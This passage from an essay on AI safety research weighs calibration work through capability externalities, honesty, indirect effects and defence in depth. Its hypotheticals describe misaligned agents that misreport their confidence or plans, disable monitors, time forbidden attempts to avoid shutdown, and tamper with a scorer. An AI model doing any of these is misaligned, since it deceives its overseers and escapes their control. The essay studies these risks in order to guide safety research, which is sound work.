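Hendrycks and Woodside expect no effect on capability mainly because many calibration methods only relabel a finished model's outputs.

Discrimination is different. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. It produces two independent answers and keeps the one in which it is more confident. If both are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. If exactly one is right, the chance of keeping it equals the AUROC for answers to the same question. The model's accuracy is then

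0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × AUROC = 0.36 + 0.48 × AUROC

| AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 69.6% |
| 0.9 | 79.2% |
| 1 | 84% |

A model that can recognise its own mistakes can correct some of them. An agent could use the same ability to decide when to check its work or try another approach, and would complete more tasks. Confidence thresholds, monitors and busy operators also depend more on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, than on accurate confidence labels, so the part of the research with the most safety benefit is also the part most likely to raise capability.

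The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. Most tests measure AUROC across different questions, so a model can do well by recognising which questions are hard. That is enough for deciding when to abstain, but it does not help the model choose between two answers to one question. Hathidara's agents mostly learned to recognise hard questions.

The experiment by Damani and colleagues is a more direct test. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on general capability alongside its effect on safety, which this experiment allows. The calibration reward raised AUROC well above chance, while accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on familiar questions and rose by 2.3 on unfamiliar ones. For this small model, the side effect on capability was minor compared with the improvement in its confidence estimates. But these figures are for one answer per question, and a developer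 who sampled many answers and kept the most confident might gain more accuracy.

### The dispute over capabilities externalities

A capabilities externality is an increase in a model's general abilities as a side effect of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that such increases have a mixed effect on safety, since a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also act more destructively. They want researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and they suggest that more cautious researchers avoid raising general capabilities at all.

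Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument depends partly on how many people already work on capabilities. Safety researchers can leave that work to others and later use the more capable models for their own studies. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the idea that a well-intentioned company should race to build powerful AI before its competitors. They find it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

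Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Raising accuracy clearly raises general capability, so they advise researchers who want a clear safety benefit to work on calibration and honesty instead.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rejected the division between capability and alignment work in early 2023. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said people talk about the two as if they were independent, but "they're almost the same thing". He added that progress on capability had made OpenAI's systems safer, and that the reverse was also true. One reply is that what matters is how safe a system is once it reaches a given level of capability. Making weak systems stronger sooner does not help with this, because weak systems would not have taken control from people anyway.

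Other critics accept that answer and still oppose a policy of avoiding all externalities. Paul Christiano (2023), who had worked on training models with human feedback, defends that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He warns that if the alignment community deliberately avoids any problem whose solution would make AI systems more useful, it will lack the engineering experience to put its later ideas into practice. He also thinks the training method mattered little to companies' profits at the time, partly because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well.

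Critics can make the trade-off explicit:

Net value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI development

Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, and another takes the same effort but produces 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. If each unit of acceleration does enough harm to cancel X units of safety, the second project's net benefit is 10 − X, so it is better than the first whenever X is below 9. A policy of avoiding externalities would rule it out whatever the value of X.

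Much then depends on how much safety work speeds up AI progress. One critic guesses that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Supporters of the policy argue that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, brought forward ChatGPT, which drew Google and billions of dollars into the race. Critics reply that OpenAI caused the excitement by giving the public free access, and that Anthropic had trained a similar chatbot much earlier without publicising it. Neither side has measured the effect, and a few influential projects could matter more than the average.

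Supporters also argue that a simple rule against raising capability is harder for researchers to interpret in their own favor than the ratio of safety to capability. The ratio might be the right standard in theory, but researchers who apply it to their own work have an interest in the answer. A comment on *a note about differential technological development*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that most of the supposed benefits lie in the future, so people can argue for almost any conclusion and will want to conclude that their own work is good.

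Both supporters and critics of the strict rule could back most calibration research. Correcting a finished model's labels has practically no effect on its abilities, so the rule allows it. Improving discrimination may have some effect, which a critic would accept if the safety benefit were large enough. A supporter would want researchers to check whether the model's accuracy rises when it can choose among several answers.

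Calibration may still speed up the use of AI. Hospitals and banks find it hard to use chatbots that confidently state falsehoods, so fixing this would make the chatbots more valuable. Supporters of the strict rule rightly distinguish commercial value from general capability. The medical assistant from the earlier example would know no more about drugs once its confidence was accurate, but a hospital might then buy it, and more patients would depend on it.

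*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes how this could do harm. Making a system somewhat safer can push it into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for the developer to use but still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 10, all of it to the developer, and an accident would cause harm of 1,000, only 100 of it to the developer.

| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain from use | Expected gain for everyone together | Decision |
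|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | −190 | Do not use |
| 5% | +5 | −40 | Use |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | +5 | Use |

If calibration reduced the chance of an accident from 20% to 5%, the developer would start using the system, and people would be worse off than if it had gone unused. If the developer was going to use the system anyway, the same improvement would help, raising the expected gain for everyone from −190 to −40. Intense competition among AI companies makes it fairly likely that a developer would use the system anyway, though OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a release on safety grounds shows that companies sometimes hold systems back.

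Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the related worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier use. They agree that researchers should guard against this, as people in other industries do, but do not think it is a reason to stop safety work.

### A model that is unsure but states that it is sure

Hendrycks and Woodside define an honest model as one that outputs only what it believes to be true. They say that honesty reduces many inherent hazards because it would be far harder for a completely honest model to deceive people about its plans. They do not say the same of calibration, but calibration and honesty overlap when a model states its own confidence.

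Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. Its internal confidence, its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, may differ from the confidence it states.

| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Actually right | Is the statement calibrated? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 95% | 60% | No | No |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | No | Yes |
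| 95% | 60% | 60% | Yes | No |

The error in the stated confidence has two parts:

Stated − actual = (stated − internal) + (internal − actual)

The first part of the error is a failure of honesty, and the second is a failure of self-knowledge. In the second row, the whole 35-point error is a failure of honesty. In the third row, it is a failure of self-knowledge, because the model accurately reports its own estimate but that estimate is too high. An outside tester who compared stated confidence with results would measure the same error in both cases.

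Training the model in the second row to state 60% would improve both its calibration and its honesty, because it would then report what it holds to be true, which is Hendrycks and Woodside's definition of honesty. If honesty reduces inherent hazards, this calibration work would too. The criticism still holds if the developer only adds software that replaces "95%" with "60%", since the model would be as prone as before to overstate its confidence. It also holds for the third row, where the model has no different internal estimate to report.

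A critic could reply that the dishonesty worth worrying about is strategic. Hendrycks and Woodside are concerned about a model that states something it in some sense knows to be false in order to gain an advantage. Models probably overstate their confidence simply because raters and benchmarks reward confident answers. A model could stop doing this on trivia questions and still lie about its plans. Training that rewards a model for misreporting its own estimates seems a poor basis for honesty in general, but this argument only justifies doing the research and is not itself an empirical finding.

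Researchers also have trouble measuring a model's internal confidence. They often use the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, but these measure how likely a wording is. A model might have high confidence that the answer is Paris but split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris".

Measurements from 2026 suggest that models' stated confidence sometimes leaves out information that their internal probabilities contain. Zhang, Xiong and Wu's statistical model, which used those probabilities, separated agents' successes from failures better than the agents' stated confidence did on SimpleQA, but only slightly better on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The agents' extreme overconfidence on the hardest questions may therefore be mostly a failure of self-knowledge. This evidence is indirect, because the statistical model had also learned from records of earlier attempts and could have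 found patterns that the agents were unable to report.

A model's behaviour is a third indication of what it believes, and it can conflict with the other two. For example, the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, and it is unclear whether they misreported their beliefs or failed to act on them.

A good calibration score is also weak evidence of honesty, because it is an average. Suppose a model gives calibrated answers to 10,000 factual questions but lies when asked 10 questions about its plans, stating 99% confidence in each lie. The lies add only about 0.001 to its expected calibration error. Developers would need to test for such lies separately, but they often have no correct answer to check a model's account of its plans against.

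Calibration could help to reveal dangerous tendencies that an honest model doesn't know it has. Hendrycks and Woodside report a criticism of honesty research, that selecting for powerful and honest models might produce models that tend to gain the upper hand without knowing it. Suppose a developer asks a model how likely it is to disable a monitor in a certain kind of situation. The model sincerely answers 1%, but disables the monitor in 30 of 200 simulated trials, or 15%. A perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong, but comparing the model's prediction with its behaviour would reveal the problem, unless the model recognised the simulations and behaved differently in them.

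Asking an honest model about its intentions protects people only as far as the model can predict its own behaviour. Most calibration research uses questions about the outside world, and good calibration on those may not carry over to questions about the model itself.

Like better discrimination, honesty research could make models more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside note that lie detection might uncover knowledge a model had not been using, which developers could draw on.

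### What a misaligned or misused system gains

Accurate self-knowledge helps a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Suppose a misaligned agent wants to do something its developer has forbidden, and the developer will shut it down if it tries and fails. The agent will have 100 opportunities, of which 10 offer a 95% chance of success and 90 offer a 20% chance, for an average of 27.5%. It will try only once, and only if it believes its chance of success is above 90%.

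| The agent's self-knowledge | What it does | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: gives every opportunity 95% | Tries at the first opportunity | 27.5% |
| Calibrated without discrimination: gives every opportunity 27.5% | Never tries | 0% |
| Calibrated with discrimination | Waits for one of the ten good opportunities | 95% |

In this example, correcting the agent's average confidence makes it harmless, while teaching it to tell good opportunities from bad ones makes it much more dangerous. The first correction also has a drawback, because the agent in the second row still has the forbidden aim but gives no sign of it. An overconfident agent usually fails, which alerts the developer.

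Under the threshold rule, calibration will not restrain an agent that loses nothing by failing, as when the developer seldom notices failed attempts or does nothing about them.

A good confidence score would similarly help someone who misuses a model. A person using a chatbot for fraud has to decide which answers to rely on, as any other user does, and the score would save them from wasted effort and from mistakes that might expose them. It adds little if they can easily check the answers themselves, but more if checking is difficult or likely to attract attention. Restricting who can use a model and what it will help with is a more direct defence than leaving its confidence inaccurate.

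Experiments on self-prediction give limited guidance about the size of this danger. Hathidara's agents could recognise tasks they were likely to fail, which would help a misaligned agent avoid hopeless plans. They were much worse at recognising which attempt at a task would succeed, a skill a misaligned agent would need to choose when to act. But Hathidara's agents ran on a small model and played text-based games. The attack on Hugging Face involved far more capable agents, and at least one of them made fairly sensible judgements about the odds of success for different ways to tamper with the scorer.

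Overconfidence may currently give people some protection by leading misaligned systems to act too early, but relying on this would be unwise. Overconfidence also causes accidents, and models may lose it as developers train them to complete longer tasks, whether or not safety researchers work on calibration.

The benefits in well-meant use can be just as large. Suppose an agent trying to help its user has 100 tasks, ten with a 95% chance of success and 90 with a 20% chance. If it is overconfident and does them all, it will make 72.5 mistakes on average. If it can tell which tasks it is likely to get right, it will do those ten, ask a person about the rest, and average 0.5 mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a similar trade-off for planning. An agent that plans further ahead can achieve more difficult goals, but it might also act more prudently and avoid irreversible actions.

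Which effect matters more depends on the systems and the stakes. If nearly all agents have acceptable goals and people can recover from the occasional bad one, better self-knowledge prevents many accidents and adds only modest harm. But if a single agent could take control permanently, one well-timed attempt could do more harm than all the prevented accidents would have done.

Developers can change the balance by choosing who receives the estimate. A separate program that reads an agent's internal probabilities, like the one built by Zhang and colleagues, can warn an operator without telling the agent anything. Training the agent to predict its own success gives the agent the estimate first, so people depend on the agent to report it honestly. An agent might privately put its chance of completing a dangerous task at 90% but tell its developer 20%. The developer would then not know what the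 agent can do, which Hendrycks and Mazeika warn makes a system harder to control.

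## How to judge an indirect contribution to safety

Hendrycks and Woodside record a second criticism of interpretable uncertainty. According to this criticism, the research may help, but many of its effects are indirect or depend on how people and organisations behave, so "we should only support work that has direct impact (linear causal influence)". Research has a direct effect if it reduces risk through a short causal chain that acts on a named hazard, vulnerability or failure. It has a diffuse effect if it works through contributing factors, such as the cost of safety features or an organisation's attitude to safety.

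Research can have a direct effect without reducing an inherent hazard. When Hendrycks and Mazeika filled out their risk questionnaire for a study of anomaly detection, they wrote under direct effects that the method "directly reduces exposure to hazards". By the same standard, a confidence threshold that stops an agent before a mistaken deletion has a direct effect, even though the agent's goals stay the same. Requiring direct impact is therefore mainly an objection to confidence scores that people have to read, and to calibration work that supports testing and monitoring.

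### Why a short causal chain is too strict a test

Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require all safety work to reduce risk directly. Older methods of analysing accidents look for a root cause that starts a sequence of events leading to a failure. But accidents often have several causes, some of which reinforce each other. A funder who insists on a direct link to a failure will overlook causes that do not fit a simple sequence.

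Reversing the cuts in training staff, for example, might have helped to prevent the explosion at Texas City, but the link is indirect, because a better trained operator might still have trusted the faulty transmitter's reading. The same is true of shorter working weeks and better communication between shifts. Together these changes would probably have made the accident much less likely, but a rule of supporting only direct measures would have excluded each of them.

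The same accident shows the value of direct measures. Moving the office trailers away from the drum would probably have saved all 15 people who died, through a very short causal chain. Accidents with many causes are a reason to support indirect work as well as direct work, but not to prefer it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika list many contributing factors, including the resources of safety teams, competitive pressure and the judgement of leaders. They quote Leveson's view that safety culture is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Calibration research is most relevant to two other factors on their list. Better monitoring tools could make operators less likely to tire of alarms and ignore them, and cheaper safety features would make developers more likely to include them.

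Evidence for diffuse effects usually comes from many cases. A doctor cannot prove that smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, but researchers can compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can study existential catastrophes this way, because at most one can happen. Supporters of indirect work point instead to factors that have reduced accidents in other industries.

Critics doubt that these lessons apply to AI. Other industries became safer partly by learning from their accidents, and their engineers were more intelligent than the machines they controlled. This objection is serious for a system that could take control permanently. It is much weaker for a hospital's AI assistant, whose mistakes are frequent enough for people to count and rarely stop them from correcting it.

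### When indirect work loses its purpose

Supporters of indirect work acknowledge that research only remotely linked to its aim can drift away from that aim. Researchers who entered a field to prevent catastrophes may start to care more about an intermediate goal, and people who join later may never have cared about catastrophes. Supporters therefore think that funders and researchers who do care have to keep checking that the work is still relevant.

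Calibration research is especially prone to this because a researcher can reduce calibration error just by adjusting a finished model's confidence scores. One correction that Afrin and Shihab tried on AI graders slightly reduced the average error but, in one test, led a program to make much worse decisions. If researchers were rewarded only for lowering calibration error, this correction would count as progress.

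A critic can add that almost any project could be justified as an "indirect" contribution to safety. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika include the computing power available to safety teams among their contributing factors. A company that makes faster chips could therefore claim to be improving AI safety, even though its chips would also help every developer of dangerous systems. Naming a contributing factor is not enough to show that a project reduces risk.

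### Five questions about an indirect benefit

Both sides could settle much of their disagreement by asking the same questions about each project:

1. What are the steps between the research and a lower chance of harm?
2. What is the evidence for each step?
3. Which step is weakest?
4. What would have happened without the research?
5. Does the safeguard fail in the same situations as other safeguards?

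Consider a confidence display that warns an operator when an AI agent is about to make a dangerous mistake. The display gives a warning in 90% of dangerous episodes. The operator pays attention to 40% of the warnings, understands 90% of those, and is in time to prevent the harm in half of the remaining cases. The share of dangerous episodes averted is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.162

Now suppose better calibration makes the warnings more believable, so the operator takes 80% of them seriously. The table shows the effect for this agent and for a much faster one, which the operator can stop in time in only 1% of cases.

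| | Warning given | Heeded | Understood | In time | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent, before | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 16.2% |
| Slow agent, after | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Fast agent, before | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.32% |
| Fast agent, after | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.65% |

Calibration doubles the share of harm averted for both agents, but the gain is about 16 percentage points for the slow agent and a third of a point for the fast one. A report that calibration had "doubled the effectiveness of oversight" would be true of both. For the fast agent, a developer would do better to improve the weakest step, which is intervening in time. If 5% of interventions came in time instead of 1%, oversight would avert 1.62% of the harm, even if the operator still ignored most warnings.

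All these figures are illustrative. Multiplying them is correct only if each is the share of cases that pass a step, out of those that passed every earlier step. For example, the extra warnings that the operator now heeds might be harder to understand than the others. If that lowered the share understood from 90% to 70%, the slow agent's total would be 25.2% instead of 32.4%.

People may also respond to an improvement in one step by weakening another. A company that sees its operators heeding more warnings might let the agent work faster. If operators were then in time in only 20% of cases, the total would be

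0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.130

This is lower than the original 16.2%, although the confidence scores are better. Feedback of this kind is one reason accident researchers distrust simple chains. A chain is still useful for finding weak steps, as long as people check whether changing one step affects the others.

### Evidence for each step

Researchers have good evidence that training can make a model's confidence more accurate, but much of it comes from small models, and the improvement is smaller on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence that operators would then heed more warnings is weaker. The accurate but neglected alarm at Texas City suggests that people heed a warning when it distinguishes dangerous situations from safe ones, which calibration alone does not ensure. Experiments on how people use uncertainty have mostly involved simpler tasks than overseeing an agent, so they do not establish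 the hoped-for increase from 40% to 80%.

Whether the operator responds in time depends mostly on how the developer builds the system. If the software holds every action that triggers a warning until a person approves it, the operator can no longer overlook a warning or respond too late, but can still approve a dangerous action by mistake. If the display gives a warning in 90% of dangerous episodes and the operator decides correctly in 90% of those, this design averts 81% of the harm, however fast the agent is. It also causes a delay whenever a warning is false.

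Even this design does little about a misaligned agent. Such an agent can take harmful actions with high confidence, so a warning based on low confidence might appear in only 2% of dangerous episodes. With the same operator, the software would then avert 1.8% of the harm.

Direct research also depends on several steps, and adoption may be the weakest. Research on power-averseness would reduce an inherent hazard, but Hendrycks and Woodside report the criticism that it could make models less valuable, especially in war, and that few organisations want to limit their own power. If power-averse training prevented 90% of dangerous episodes but only 5% of developers used it, it would prevent 4.5% of episodes overall. If 60% of developers adopted better calibration, and it averted an extra 16.2% of the harm for each of them, it would avert an extra 9.7% overall.

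A critic can answer that the comparison depends on the kind of danger. If agents act too fast for an operator to stop them, the gain from calibration would be about 0.2% even with 60% adoption, so power-averse training would do far more good despite its low adoption. The comparison also holds adoption fixed, although regulation could raise it.

### What would have happened anyway

Calibration research deserves credit only for preventing harm that other measures would not have prevented. In the example with the slow agent, it prevents an extra 16.2% of the harm. If the company also keeps backups that would have undone the damage in half of those cases, the gain falls to 8.1%.

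Companies may also improve calibration without help from safety researchers, since customers such as hospitals and banks have good reason to want it. If safety research brings an improvement forward by two years, it should get credit for the accidents prevented in those two years, not for all the improvement's later benefits. That period could matter a great deal if developers build a very dangerous system during it.

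Companies have less reason to work on accuracy in rare situations, or on calibration when somebody is trying to deceive the model, because customers seldom see these failures and ordinary tests may not reveal them. A safety researcher is therefore more likely to make a difference by working on these problems than by lowering the average error on common questions.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give two reasons why early work can matter even if others would eventually do it. The first is that most safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated the share at about 75%. The second is that adding a safety feature later usually costs more and is sometimes impossible. For example, the designers of many early internet protocols paid little attention to security, and the resulting problems persist today.

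The other reason is that governments and companies make important decisions quickly in a crisis, and tend to use whatever ideas are available. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that methods for detecting anomalies might by then be simple and reliable enough to include in regulation. Calibration research could similarly support a rule requiring developers to publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such figures in the reports on recent models they checked. The rule would be easy to write, but if it covered only average calibration error, developers could satisfy it by relabelling their models' confidence.

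### Safeguards that fail together

Safety engineers often use several safeguards at once, so that one can work when another fails. This approach, called defence in depth, depends on the safeguards having different weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of

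0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same situations, the probability is still 10%, and the other nine techniques add nothing.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that could make them fail, including sudden jumps in ability, models that learn to deceive their developers early in training, and AI systems that collude with one another. Three of the cheapest methods (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) were vulnerable to the same five conditions. By contrast, debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers alter a model's internal representations, had only one clear weakness in common.

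Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain. They based it on theoretical arguments and did not estimate how often each method would fail. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, so they did not assess most uses of calibration. However, they consider the methods they left out promising additions to defence in depth because these differ so much from the ones they compared.

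They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails along with everything else. Suppose a monitor misses 10 out of 100 dangerous actions, and a company can add one of two further checks:

| Second check | Misses on its own | Misses among the monitor's 10 | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another monitor, similar to the first | 10 out of 100 | 8 | 8 |
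| A confidence threshold | 60 out of 100 | 6 | 6 |

The threshold is much worse on its own, but it is the better addition because its failures are independent of the first monitor's. If the threshold also missed nine of the ten cases that the first monitor misses, the company should choose the second monitor.

Confidence scores may well share weaknesses with other safeguards. An unfamiliar situation can make an agent confidently wrong, and a monitor trained on similar data may miss the same mistake. An anomaly detector built from different data would add more protection in that case. An agent that hides its plans from a monitor could also misreport its confidence.

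People can also make safeguards fail together. At Texas City, the safety reviewers trusted the tower's instruments, so nobody had prepared for an overflow if the instruments failed. A company that removed its backups because its agents had become well calibrated would be unprepared in the same way if their calibration failed. To know whether calibration adds to defence in depth, developers therefore have to check which other safeguards it leads people to drop.

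### A risk questionnaire for calibration research

Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet is a questionnaire meant to help researchers explain how their work affects existential risk. The first eight questions are about the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, the next six are about whether it also makes models more capable, and the last is for other remarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer decides whether a project is worthwhile.

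The table applies some of the questions to two uses of calibrated confidence. The answers are an independent assessment, not Hendrycks and Mazeika's.

| Question | Confidence shown to an operator | Confidence threshold in software |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failures does it directly affect? | Few, since the effect depends on the operator's response | Confident mistakes by an agent with acceptable goals |
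| Which contributing factors does it affect? | Monitoring tools, human error, alarm fatigue | Fail-safes, defence in depth, cost of safety features |
| Are the results fragile? | Yes, there is little evidence from people overseeing current agents | Yes, many training results come from small models and weaken on unfamiliar inputs |
| Does it strongly depend on human reliability? | Yes | Not while the system runs, though people set the threshold |
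| Does it strongly conflict with capability or profit? | Mostly not | Sometimes, since abstaining leaves tasks undone |

Hendrycks and Mazeika give fragility heavy weight because they think AI research has plenty of plausible ideas, so an untested one has relatively little value. They consider a result fragile if researchers have not shown it on leading models or difficult tasks. By this standard, calibration researchers would strengthen their case most by testing their methods on agents like those that companies now use.

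The question about competition tests whether developers would adopt a method voluntarily. If a method strongly conflicts with profit, Hendrycks and Mazeika take that as evidence that it will not work without firm regulation. Developers have commercial reasons to provide accurate confidence scores, but fewer to set a strict threshold.

Another question is whether the research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life in some future scenario. For calibration, one such scenario is an AI system that controls a power grid and misreads an unusual fault during a winter storm. If the system is overconfident in its diagnosis, it cuts power to hospitals and heated shelters, whereas if it detects its uncertainty, it leaves the grid as it is and calls an engineer. This scenario is an accident, but it is much harder to construct one in which calibration stops a system that intends to cause harm.

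Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask whether a system could plausibly ever do much better than people at the task. If human performance is close to the limit, an AI system as capable as a person could solve the problem without earlier research. Human performance does not appear to be close to the limit for calibration, since a future system could plausibly give better estimates than people, especially on questions beyond human knowledge. Human-level AI would therefore not automatically make the research unnecessary.

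### Whether relying on people counts for or against

Some of the questionnaire's criteria seem to conflict. Better monitoring tools and fewer human errors count in a project's favour as diffuse effects, but strong dependence on human reliability counts against it. A confidence display has both features, because it helps operators avoid errors but only if they respond to it.

When research improves safety by helping people oversee AI, it matters whether those people would be there anyway. If a hospital already relies on a pharmacist to check doses, a more accurate confidence score makes that reliance less risky by helping the pharmacist catch more errors. But if the hospital introduces an AI assistant that it would have considered too dangerous without a pharmacist watching the confidence score, the score has made the hospital more dependent on a person who may be tired or busy.

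Hendrycks and Mazeika's answers for the study of an "artificial conscience" in text-based games suggest another distinction, between relying on people before a system operates and relying on them while it operates. People had labelled all the moral scenarios in the games, but Hendrycks and Mazeika did not count this as a dependence on human reliability, because the method did not need people during operation. A software threshold is similar, since engineers choose and test it in advance, when they have time to find their mistakes, whereas an operator reading a display has to be right at the moment of danger.

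This favours research that uses a system's confidence to trigger automatic controls, but showing that confidence to people can still be useful. If nobody can specify in advance what the system should do when its confidence is low, a person has to decide, and accurate information about the system's uncertainty could help them decide well.

### Where one more researcher would help most

Even research with a real effect may not be the best use of a researcher's time. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend comparing problems by their importance (how much substantial progress would reduce risk), neglectedness (how little attention they receive) and tractability (how much progress additional resources would bring).

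These factors matter "at the margin", meaning that they concern the effect of one more researcher or grant, not the value of the whole field. Suppose a field's benefit is proportional to the square root of the number of people in it. Say a field with 100 researchers has a benefit of 10√100 = 100, and a field with four has a benefit of 4√4 = 8. The large field is more valuable overall, but one more researcher adds 10√101 − 100 ≈ 0.50 to the large field and 4√5 − 8 ≈ 0.94 to the small one, almost twice as much.

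Interpretable uncertainty scores poorly on the 2022 ratings. Its ratings for the three factors multiply to 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, and only transparency, at 3, has a lower product among the twelve problems. Honest AI, power-averseness, moral decision-making and cyberdefence all have 18. Hendrycks and Mazeika publish the same ratings but do not multiply them, and they describe the ratings as rough estimates that will probably change.

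The product is low mainly because the field is crowded, which is little evidence about the value of its existing research. A rating for the whole field can also hide neglected problems within it, such as calibration under attack. If that problem had three dots for neglectedness and the other ratings stayed the same, its product would be 12, the same as anomaly detection's. A funder could therefore reasonably turn down another method for relabelling a model's confidence and support a study of how attackers make a monitor overconfident.

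Importance is also the rating most open to dispute. Even two dots may be too many if most of the danger comes from systems with the wrong goals, but two may be too few if the danger comes largely from mistakes by systems with the right goals, or if better monitoring turns out to depend on accurate confidence estimates.

### Spreading research over several approaches

Some supporters of indirect work argue that the field should diversify its research, as an investor diversifies a portfolio, because nobody knows which dangers will matter most or what the first very powerful systems will look like. Each researcher could still specialise in one approach. As a warning against concentration, they cite the years when safety researchers devoted much of their effort to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and comparatively little to other kinds of deep learning, which later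 proved at least as promising.

One critic objects that the comparison with finance is misleading. Investors diversify because they dislike large swings in their wealth, and they accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. People who want to prevent a catastrophe want its probability to be as low as possible, so for them a steadier but smaller reduction is worse.

The objection is correct, but spreading out can also lower the probability of catastrophe itself. Suppose 100 researchers can work on two approaches, A and B, and either approach would be enough to prevent a catastrophe if it succeeded. With all 100 researchers, A has a 40% chance of success. With 50 researchers each, A has a 30% chance and B has a 20% chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, splitting the researchers gives a total chance of

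1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

Splitting is better here because the second 50 researchers add only 10 percentage points to A's chance, and would do more good on B.

The result changes if approach A helps only once it is mature. If A had only a 5% chance of success with 50 researchers, splitting the researchers would give a total chance of 24%, and all 100 should work on A. The critic raises this possibility and adds that safety research is so small that some fields may not have reached diminishing returns. Splitting is also the worse choice if B can succeed only where A would succeed anyway. The total chance is then 30% because B adds nothing to it, just as safeguards with shared weaknesses add little protection.

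The critic still agrees that a variety of research is probably worthwhile, partly because researchers learn which approaches are promising by trying them. People also differ in their talents, and a good statistician may achieve more in calibration than in a field that seems more important. These reasons justify funding some calibration research, but they don't determine how much. They would also support any other approach with a reasonable chance of helping, so calibration research still has to meet the same tests as the alternatives.

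### How experts rank the alternatives

Expert opinion offers some evidence about whether indirect work is worth supporting. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. For importance, the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they used the same scale to rate whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

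Research that forecasts which new abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, with 21.25 out of 25. Tests for dangerous weapons knowledge ranked second, followed by tests for deception and similar behaviour, then oversight and monitoring of AI agents. By O'Brien and colleagues' count, nine of the top 15 areas emphasise evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm rather than removing its root causes. Most of these areas would fail a strict requirement of direct impact, since testing a model for deception does not make it honest.

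None of the 15 areas has uncertainty or calibration in its name. The experts may still have considered such research important, because an area can miss the top 15 of 105 and still have a good score. Calibration research may also contribute to areas on the list, such as oversight of agents (ranked fourth) and methods of evaluation (fourteenth), which both depend on knowing how far to trust a monitor or a test result. But an organisation that wanted to improve oversight could fund it directly, and would choose calibration research only if poor confidence scores were holding oversight back.

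The rankings are too uncertain to settle the matter. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and they rated only areas they knew, so some averages come from very few people. Three experts rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have fallen from first to sixth. Two of the 15 areas also score below 4 for tractability, the minimum O'Brien and colleagues set for the list.

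Experts who volunteer to rate their own fields may also overrate them, and a two-year horizon favours tests and monitoring tools over slower work on root causes. O'Brien and colleagues found that some areas, such as security for model weights and understanding how models reason, scored highly for importance but much lower for tractability, and suggested that they need larger and longer programmes. They collected the answers between December 2024 and March 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face, so the experts might rank the areas differently today.
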